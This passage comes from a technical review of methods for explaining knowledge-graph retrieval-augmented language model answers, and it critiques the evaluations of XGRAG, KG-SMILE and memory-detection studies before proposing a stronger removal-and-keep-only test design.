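| FAICO-style | 31.3 | 69.9 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
| LightRAG (2,946 questions) | 49.3 | 44.3 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 36.4 |

Microsoft's GraphRAG produced usable output in only 30% of cases, so its average of 13.6% is a poor measure of how it uses evidence. LightRAG's run was also incomplete.

Replacing the answer caused the largest drop for the first three systems, which fits the idea that a model's memory makes it less likely to accept false facts. But a choice scored as wrong could be the true answer, the "insufficient" option or the fourth option, and Pham and colleagues don't report how often each occurred. The broken-path results lack the same breakdown, so we can't tell whether the always-retrieve system was answering from memory or guessing when it failed to choose "insufficient".

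The averages also don't determine how many answers changed. The always-retrieve system was right on 60.9% of intact graphs and 54.6% of broken ones, so it could have been right both times, switching from the true answer to "insufficient", on anywhere from 15% to 55% of questions. Results for each question would give the exact share. Accuracy on broken graphs can be misleading on its own, since the FAICO-style system was right on 69.9% of them but only 31.3% of intact ones.

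The deletions were also flawed, because about 99% of the broken graphs contained the words "Unknown entity". A model could learn or guess from that label alone that something was missing.

Pham and colleagues also tested a classifier that used only the question to predict whether the model could answer from memory, and skipped retrieval if so. One version skipped retrieval for 68% of questions. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on intact graphs and by 9.7 points on graphs with a replaced answer, as expected if memory can substitute for true facts but not for false ones.

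The numbers are hard to reconcile, however. When the system skips retrieval for a question, it should give the same answer whatever the graph contains, so it can be right for only one of the intact, broken and replaced versions. To reach the reported totals, it would have to average at least 84% accuracy across the three versions on the questions it did retrieve for. When it retrieved for every question, it averaged 53%.

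### Relevant facts that don't support an answer

After the currency triple is deleted, (Paris, capital of, France) is still relevant to the question, but it doesn't name a currency. To study this, Pham and colleagues trained a network to score how relevant each fact was and how well the graph as a whole supported an answer. They placed the relevance scores next to the unchanged graph in the prompt. In one version, a separate check selected "insufficient" whenever the support score was too low. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B generated the answers throughout.

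| What the system used | Intact | Broken path | Similar entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 62.8 | 55.4 | 62.1 |
| Graph and relevance scores | 69.0 | 47.4 | 66.6 |
| Graph, relevance scores and support check | 69.0 | 67.9 | 60.1 |

Relevance scores improved accuracy on all four versions of the graph that still supported an answer, including a gain of 7.55 points when the graph contained a replacement. They lowered accuracy by 8 points on broken paths. Pham and colleagues conclude that emphasising the remaining relevant facts makes the model more likely to answer when the correct response is that the information is insufficient.

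In the Paris example, this can happen if the remaining triple identifies France and the euro comes from the model's memory. The answer then comes partly from the graph and partly from training, so it would be wrong to call the whole answer "retrieved" or "remembered". Deleting the first triple and then the second, with a memory check for each, would give a more accurate description.

The support check corrected the problem on broken paths. Together with the relevance scores, it raised average accuracy across all five versions to 62.8%, from 57.2% with the graph alone. It also rejected some graphs that contained the answer, so accuracy with similar entities was lower than with the graph alone. The "Unknown entity" label may have made broken graphs easier for the check to detect.

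### Trying to detect memory from removal scores

Replacement takes a new generation for each fact, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether ordinary removal scores could identify answers that came from memory. They compared attribution methods against the labels from their replacement experiment. An AUC of 0.5 means a method distinguishes between the two sources, memory and retrieved facts, no better than chance.

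| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.541 to 0.667 across six models |
| Remove all passages and score the sentence | 0.619 to 0.751 across six models |
| ContextCite, with 64 random removals | 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B |
| Compare predictions at the disputed value, with and without passages | 0.697 to 0.877 across six models |

Deletion does poorly because it removes support for the original value without supplying an alternative. If a second passage or the model's memory can supply the same value, the probability of that value barely drops, whichever source the model originally used. But the labels come from replacement and share its weaknesses, so a low AUC shows only that deletion and replacement often disagree. It doesn't show that replacement correctly identifies what happened in the original run.

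The best methods looked only at the token where the disputed value appears. One such comparison is

$$\Delta = \log P(v \mid q, S) - \log P(v \mid q)$$

where $v$ is the value, $q$ the question and $S$ the retrieved material, with the same preceding words of the answer in both terms. For "euro", the model is already confident, so adding the graph raises the probability very little. For "Turku" as the home of Zelvorin's maker, the rise should be large. Abbas and colleagues got similar results from the change in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The average AUC was about 0.79, compared with 0.67 when they averaged the log-probability change over the whole sentence.

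This detector identifies what the model knows more than what it used. When Qwen2.5-7B could produce a value without passages, replacement attributed 13.2% of its claims to memory, compared with 2.9% when it could not. So the model is more likely to answer from memory when it knows the value, but most known values still followed the edited passages. Among known values alone, the detector's AUC fell to 0.651. In a real answer, the detector also has to find the doubtful value, and searching every number lowered the AUC from 0.760 to 0.668 on this model. For all six models, more than half of the claims the detector flagged would have been false alarms.

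Trinh and colleagues controlled what the models knew more directly. They fine-tuned three models on one collection of cybersecurity documents but not on a second. Each of their 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with three segments from each collection. They tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, on the models before and after fine-tuning.

The methods ranked the six segments quite differently once the model had learned some of them. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orderings would score about 0.33, so the lowest results were hardly better than chance. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a segment that supports the answer still does so after the model has learned its content. In a deletion test, though, such a segment should score lower, since the model no longer needs it. Fine-tuning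 may also change rankings for reasons unrelated to the segments. Training a copy of the model on unrelated documents would measure that effect.

They also used the scores to predict whether each segment came from the fine-tuning collection. The best result was 52% correct, against 50% for random guessing, and no choice of threshold helped much. This test is hard for the methods because the labels record where each segment came from, not which source the model used. A segment from the second collection might contain facts the model had already learned in its original training.

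A model's internal activations may carry more information than its answers and probabilities. Brink, Boer and Ulmer designed some prompts to elicit answers from a passage and others to elicit answers from memory, then trained classifiers on the activations to distinguish the two. The activations differed more clearly in the middle and upper layers. This approach requires access to the model's internals, and its results are hard to verify for the euro question because the passage and memory give the same answer and no independent label shows which one the model used.

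## How well the explanations have been tested

The lack of an independent label affects every explanation method, not only those that try to detect memory. To check whether a method found the right facts, researchers need a reference list of those facts, which they can't read directly from the model. Li and colleagues built their list from text similarity. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues marked the nodes that an explanation should highlight, and Balanos and colleagues used no list.

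### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse when they test explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. In the Zelvorin example, a list containing only B ("based in") and C ("head office in") is plausible because both triples name Turku, but it isn't faithful because it omits A ("made by"), which the model needs to give the answer.

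Plausibility and faithfulness need different labels. Researchers can label plausibility by asking people which facts support the answer, or by estimating this automatically. To label faithfulness, they need to know which changes to the prompt change this particular model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people shouldn't judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need an explanation. They also rule out labels based on correct answers, because a method should explain wrong answers as well as right ones.

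An explanation can also help its users without reflecting the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers.

Abbas and colleagues had people check the labels from their replacement experiment and found that human judgement was sometimes wrong. Three annotators each read 120 items, consisting of a question, the edited passages and the model's answer, and judged whether the answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. The majority disagreed with the experiment's label on 20 of 116 items. In 18 of those, the experiment had traced the answer to the passages but the annotators attributed it to memory. Abbas and colleagues suggest that people read a plainly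 false answer as the model's own error, even when the model copied it from the passages.

People can still catch flaws in a test. In an earlier round, 15 of 18 disagreements occurred because the original value remained visible outside the edited text.

A removal score has an advantage over other kinds of explanation because it measures a real change in this model's answer. But noise, wording and substitute facts can distort it, so a good test makes new changes to the prompt and checks whether the explanation predicts their effects. Researchers have not agreed on one way to do this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rely on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

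### XGRAG's comparison with RAG-Ex

Li and colleagues tested XGRAG on 13 texts from three question sets, NarrativeQA, FairyTaleQA and TriviaQA. Most are short stories, and a few are factual articles, such as one on the 2007 Monaco Grand Prix. The paper lists five sample questions for each text but doesn't give the total number of questions. The researchers ran five open models, each with four to eight billion parameters, on a local computer.

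They compared node removal with RAG-Ex's word removal, and edge removal with sentence removal. The table gives F1 and two ranking measures. Mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the method always puts the most relevant component first and 0.5 if it always puts it second. The overlap columns give the share of the method's top 10%, 30% or 50% that is also in the same top percentage of the reference ranking. The last row gives the average score of a random ranking.

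| Method | F1 | Mean reciprocal rank | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex, words | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| XGRAG, nodes | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| RAG-Ex, sentences | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| XGRAG, edges | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Random ranking | – | – | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The headline 14.81% improvement is the relative rise in F1 from 0.54 to 0.62. XGRAG did better on all metrics for nodes but not for edges, although Li and colleagues write that it did so for both. Edge removal beat sentence removal on F1 and mean reciprocal rank, tied with it on the top 30%, and did worse on the top 10% and top 50%.

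Word removal's ranking scores are strangely low. Its overlap for the top half is 0.19, while a random order would average 0.50. Even a weak method should score near chance, so this suggests a problem in how the test ranked words or matched them to the reference. These low scores explain part of XGRAG's large lead in the ranking columns, but XGRAG's top 10% overlap of 0.66 for nodes is still far above chance.

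The F1 scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how many components carry a positive label. If a share $s$ of the components is positive, a method that calls everything important has a precision of $s$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

This reaches 0.62 when 45% of the components are positive. The paper doesn't report that share, and it probably differs between words and nodes, so 0.62 and 0.54 may not be comparable. The two methods may also have been explaining different answers, because RAG-Ex explains answers generated from text passages and XGRAG explains answers generated from a graph.

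The results for node removal varied a lot between models, on the one story for which Li and colleagues compared them ("Goldilocks and the Three Bears"):

| Model | F1 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| llava-7b | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| mistral-7b | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| deepseek-r1-7b | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| gemma3-4b | 0.44 | 0.53 |

F1 varies by 0.27, more than three times XGRAG's lead over RAG-Ex, although Li and colleagues call these variations minor. Each model also extracted its own knowledge graph from the story and wrote the answers that determined the labels. A low score could therefore come from a poor graph or an odd answer rather than from the explanation method.

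Some of the more detailed claims rest on very little data. XGRAG's advantage was largest on questions that require inference, where its top 10% overlap was more than five times that of word removal. That comparison used only the Goldilocks story and llava-7b, the model with the best scores. Only two of the sample questions for this story require inference: how Goldenhair escapes and why the bears leave their house. The story is also famous enough that it may be in a model's training data.

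### What the similarity labels reward

Li and colleagues label a component relevant if the cosine similarity between its text and the baseline answer is above 0.5. They say this approximates human intuition about relevance, so it tests plausibility.

In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked what Lucie and Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle set off to do, and it answers that they set off to wash clothes. The labels mark both the node "Clothes" and the edge recording that Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle is a washerwoman as relevant. Her occupation fits the answer, but the labels were made without removing anything from the graph, so they can't show whether the model needed that edge.

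A method could get a perfect score on this test without removing anything, just by calculating the same similarities and ranking the components by them. The test can also penalise a method for correctly identifying what the answer depends on. Suppose that in the Zelvorin example only components containing the word "Turku" pass the similarity threshold. The relevant triples are then B and C, so single removal, which identifies only A, gets an F1 of 0. Among the nodes, only "Turku" is relevant, but removing any one of Zelvorin, Halvor Labs or Turku changes the answer, so node removal would have a precision of one third, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5.

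The labels have some value because when a model copies a name from the graph, the node with that name will resemble the answer, and removing it will often change the answer. An F1 of 0.62 suggests that removal scores and text similarity agree to some extent. But a higher F1 doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful explanation, because the gain may come from ignoring facts that matter but don't resemble the answer.

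The paper is also unclear about which answer the labels refer to. The main text compares components with the model's own answer, but the list of symbols at the end defines relevance using the correct answer. These definitions give the same labels only when the model is right.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on semantic similarity introduces bias. To reduce it, they propose using language-model judges and datasets in which people have scored the relevance of each component. Those labels might recognise relevant facts better than embeddings do, but they would still measure plausibility.

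### A faithful explanation of a wrong answer

In O. Henry's *The Gift of the Magi* (Project Gutenberg edition, 2005), the gold watch already belonged to Della's husband Jim, who sold it to buy combs for her hair. So the watch was not a gift from anyone, and the correct answer to the question about Della's gift is platinum.

Li and colleagues cite the high scores for the "Della" and "Gold Watch" nodes as evidence that their method identifies the entities responsible for the model's answer, "Gold watch". It may well do so, but they also write that removing "Gold Watch" leads to an incorrect answer, although the original answer was also incorrect.

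This explanation would score well under one definition of the labels and poorly under the other. If the labels come from the model's answer, "Gold Watch" is relevant and the explanation looks accurate. If they come from the correct answer, a node for the platinum chain should rank higher, and the method would score lower for correctly identifying what the model relied on. Li and colleagues limited their evaluation to questions that "can be answered", but this example suggests that the model's answers didn't have to be right.

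The explanation gives a developer a place to start looking for the cause of the error. Connecting 21 nodes takes at least 20 edges, but the subgraph had only 15, so it was in at least six separate pieces. The extraction step may have missed the purchase of the chain, or the retriever may have left it out. Removing components can't reveal a missing fact, but a developer could test for one by adding it to the prompt. If the model answered "platinum" once the prompt contained (Della, buys, platinum fob chain), the error would probably lie in the graph or the retriever. If it still answered "Gold watch", the model would be the more likely cause.

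### Importance and position in the graph

Li and colleagues also tried to validate their scores without labels. For each question, they compared the importance ranking with the nodes' number of edges and with their PageRank, which gives more weight to links from well-linked nodes. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

Because removing a node also deletes its edges, some correlation is likely anyway, and the way they summarised the results adds a second problem. They kept only correlations with a p-value below 0.05 and classed these as weak (up to 0.4), moderate, or strong (0.6 and above). In a small graph, only a large correlation can reach significance:

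| Nodes in the subgraph | Smallest significant correlation (approximate) | Possible classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | Strong only |
| 21 | 0.43 | Moderate or strong |
| 50 | 0.28 | All three |

For a subgraph the size of the one about Della's gift, a weak correlation can't appear in the summary. Most of the significant correlations could therefore be strong even if most questions showed little or no correlation. The classes also don't distinguish positive from negative correlations, so a strong negative correlation would count as strong. Reporting the average correlation over all questions would avoid both problems.

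Short paths may also explain why Balanos and colleagues found that influence was greatest at the most and least connected nodes. They report a similar pattern for edges ranked by betweenness, the number of shortest routes through the whole graph that use a given edge. The objection is stronger for edges because on a path with only two, like the one in their medical example, one has the highest betweenness and the other the lowest, so any influential edge is at an extreme. On a path with six edges, a third of influential edges would be at an extreme by chance.

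They also found that removals near the start of a path changed the answer more often. They say this is because the path's first and last entities usually come from the question and are therefore important. But this explanation predicts an equally strong effect at the end of the path, where they found no consistent effect.

Their analysis of entity types has a similar gap. Diseases, symptoms and body parts accounted for the most changed answers, but diseases and symptoms are also the two most common types in the graph, at 31% and 18% of entities. Body parts, however, ranked above treatments even though they are less common, at 12% of entities compared with 15%. Dividing the number of changed answers by the number of removals for each type would show whether the difference between types is real.

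### KG-SMILE's ten questions

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues got average AUC scores of 0.878 at temperature 0 and 0.744 at temperature 1, but scores varied widely across their ten questions. At temperature 0, six questions scored 1.00, two scored 0.89, and two, both about neonatal diabetes, scored 0.50, which is no better than chance. Those two questions also had the lowest scores at temperature 1, 0.44 and 0.10.

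The benefit of temperature 0 looks real for these questions. It gave the higher AUC on eight of the ten and tied on the other two. If temperature made no difference, all eight would favor the same temperature less than 1% of the time. However, the paper's discussion also cites scores for questions about flurandrenolide and insulin tregopil, which aren't among the ten in its full list of results.

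Almost all the AUC values are multiples of one ninth, as we would expect if each question had one correct part of the graph competing with nine others. That would fit the division of the diabetes graph into ten parts, and an AUC of 0.89 would then mean that one wrong part scored above the right one. The test is fairly easy because many questions name the entity the explanation should find. For "What is glucose binding?", a search for the words "glucose binding" might work just as well. A comparison with keyword search would show how much the removals contribute.

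Their measure of faithfulness is unusual. They calculated the correlation between the AUC scores and the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo on external benchmarks, and concluded that explanations are more faithful where the model is more accurate. The paper gives two different sets of results:

| Temperature | Correlation in the text | Correlation in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.933 | 0.976 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.846 |

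At temperature 1 the discrepancy changes the conclusion, since 0.070 is almost no correlation and 0.846 is a strong one. Even the correct figure wouldn't measure faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a method that explained the model's mistakes as well as its successes would score equally high on both, and its scores would therefore have a low correlation with accuracy.

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues also conclude from their test of adding a triple that explanations are more stable at temperature 0. But the average overlap between old and new explanations is 0.91 at both temperatures, because a single value of 0.10 lowers the average at temperature 0.

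That value may be a misprint for 1.00. The same added triple left the explanation unchanged at temperature 1, where more variation is likely, and the paper's discussion describes the temperature 0 results as consistently high. Correcting a misprint would bring the temperature 0 average to 1.00, and the claim would hold. Otherwise, there was one large change at temperature 0 and five small ones at temperature 1.

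Stability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a method that highlighted the same node every time would be perfectly stable. Jacovi and Goldberg find that such tests rest on the assumption that explanations should stay similar when both the input and the output do. If the added triple changes the answer, the explanation should change as well, so the test needs to record both the answer and the explanation.

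### Questions with known supporting facts

Better labels are now available. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) released 32,099 questions with the triples needed to answer each one. GPT-4.1 wrote each question and a formal database query from a sample of Wikidata. Running the query against Wikidata confirmed the answer and the supporting triples.

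The 1,622 test questions have about three supporting triples each, all needed to derive the answer. As a final check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini only the supporting triples and kept a question if the model answered it correctly twice. Eight of 1,630 candidates failed, so the supporting triples are sufficient for that model to answer the remaining questions.

These labels are more informative than text similarity or the shortest path between the question and the answer. For example, one question is about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The right route goes through Gregory's child and grandchild to "saint", but the shortest path uses Gregory's own status, which is also "saint". For questions that need four steps, only 13% of the triples on shortest paths belong to the supporting subgraph. This is a concern for Balanos and colleagues' system because it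 retrieves shortest paths, and a removal test can only find facts that the system retrieved.

However, the supporting triples don't show which facts a given model used. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a question about which country contains the region that includes the village of Nieuw-Weerdinge. The supporting route goes through the municipality of Emmen to the Netherlands, but Wikidata also links the village directly to the Netherlands. If both routes are in the prompt, removing Emmen may not change the answer. A model may also have learned the answer during training. GPT-4.1 got 34% of the test questions right without any retrieved facts, and newer models would probably do better.

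About 70% of the test questions name two or more entities, which creates a further difficulty for single removal. For example, the question "Which asthma drug does Halvor Labs make?" has two supporting triples, (Zelvorin, made by, Halvor Labs) and (Zelvorin, treats, asthma). Both are needed to pick out the right drug in the full graph, but if Zelvorin is the only drug in the prompt, the model may give the same answer after either is removed. The experimenter can fix this by adding two rival drugs, one that Halvor Labs makes for an unstated purpose and one that treats asthma but has no stated maker. Removing either supporting triple then leaves two equally good candidates.

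### Designing a stronger test

With questions like these, a test can check an explanation by changing the prompt again. Let $E$ be the set of triples that the explanation lists. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which in the notation used here are

$$\text{comp}(E) = P(a_0 \mid q, S) - P(a_0 \mid q, S \setminus E)$$

$$\text{suff}(E) = P(a_0 \mid q, S) - P(a_0 \mid q, E)$$

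The first check measures how much the probability of the baseline answer falls when the listed triples are removed, which should be a large drop. The second measures how much it falls when only the listed triples are kept, which should be close to zero. The table shows both results for possible explanations of "Turku", alongside F1 against similarity labels that mark B and C as relevant.

| Triples listed | Removing them loses the answer | Keeping only them preserves the answer | F1 against similarity labels |
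|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 0 |
| B and C | Yes | No | 1.00 |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | Yes | Yes | 0.80 |
| A, B, C and D | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| D | No | No | 0 |

The similarity labels score B and C highest, which can't produce the answer without A. The full list of four triples passes both the removal and keep-only checks, so explanations need a size limit. A and B together also pass both checks, although this explanation omits C, which could replace B. A test can detect that omission only if the experimenter knows that B and C are duplicates, which is a good reason to plant duplicates.

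A full test could combine these elements as follows:

1. Choose questions with known supporting triples and ask the model each one several times without the graph. Drop any that it answers correctly, or replace the names with invented ones.
2. Build each prompt from the supporting triples, some unrelated triples and some rivals. Check that no shortcut leads to the answer.
3. In half of the prompts, add a second triple that restates one of the supporting facts in different words. A good explanation should identify the two as substitutes.
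4. Generate an explanation with each method. Include simple rankings by similarity to the answer, by number of edges and at random, which a removal method ought to beat.
5. Apply the removal and keep-only checks to lists of the same length, and compare the results with those for random sets of that size.
6. Run every prompt several times, including the unaltered one, and report the results for all questions with confidence intervals.

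The test should also include wrong answers with a known cause. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024), which tests whether language models can judge citations, describes suitable edits. It starts with a subgraph that supports an answer. Deleting a triple or a path makes a partly supportive version, and replacing the answer with another entity of the same type makes a contradictory one. The paper also finds an irrelevant subgraph with a similar structure. If a model gives the false answer from a contradictory version, a faithful explanation should point to the edited triple. This would produce cases like "Gold watch" in which the experimenter knows the source of the error. The matched graphs in *GRACE* could serve the same purpose, once someone removes the "Unknown entity" labels from the broken ones.

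Terrenzi and colleagues have already combined removal, keep-only and random controls in their study of agents, but they tested citations on only 25 questions. A larger test is feasible. With 200 questions, 30 triples in each prompt and five runs of every version, single removal takes $200 \times 31 \times 5 = 31{,}000$ short generations. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, compared with 31 points for a test of ten questions.

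Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, and recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Here that would mean reporting separate success rates for questions with and without duplicates, for one-step and multi-step questions, and for right and wrong answers. Single removal would probably do well on one-step questions without duplicates and badly wherever the experimenter had planted a substitute.
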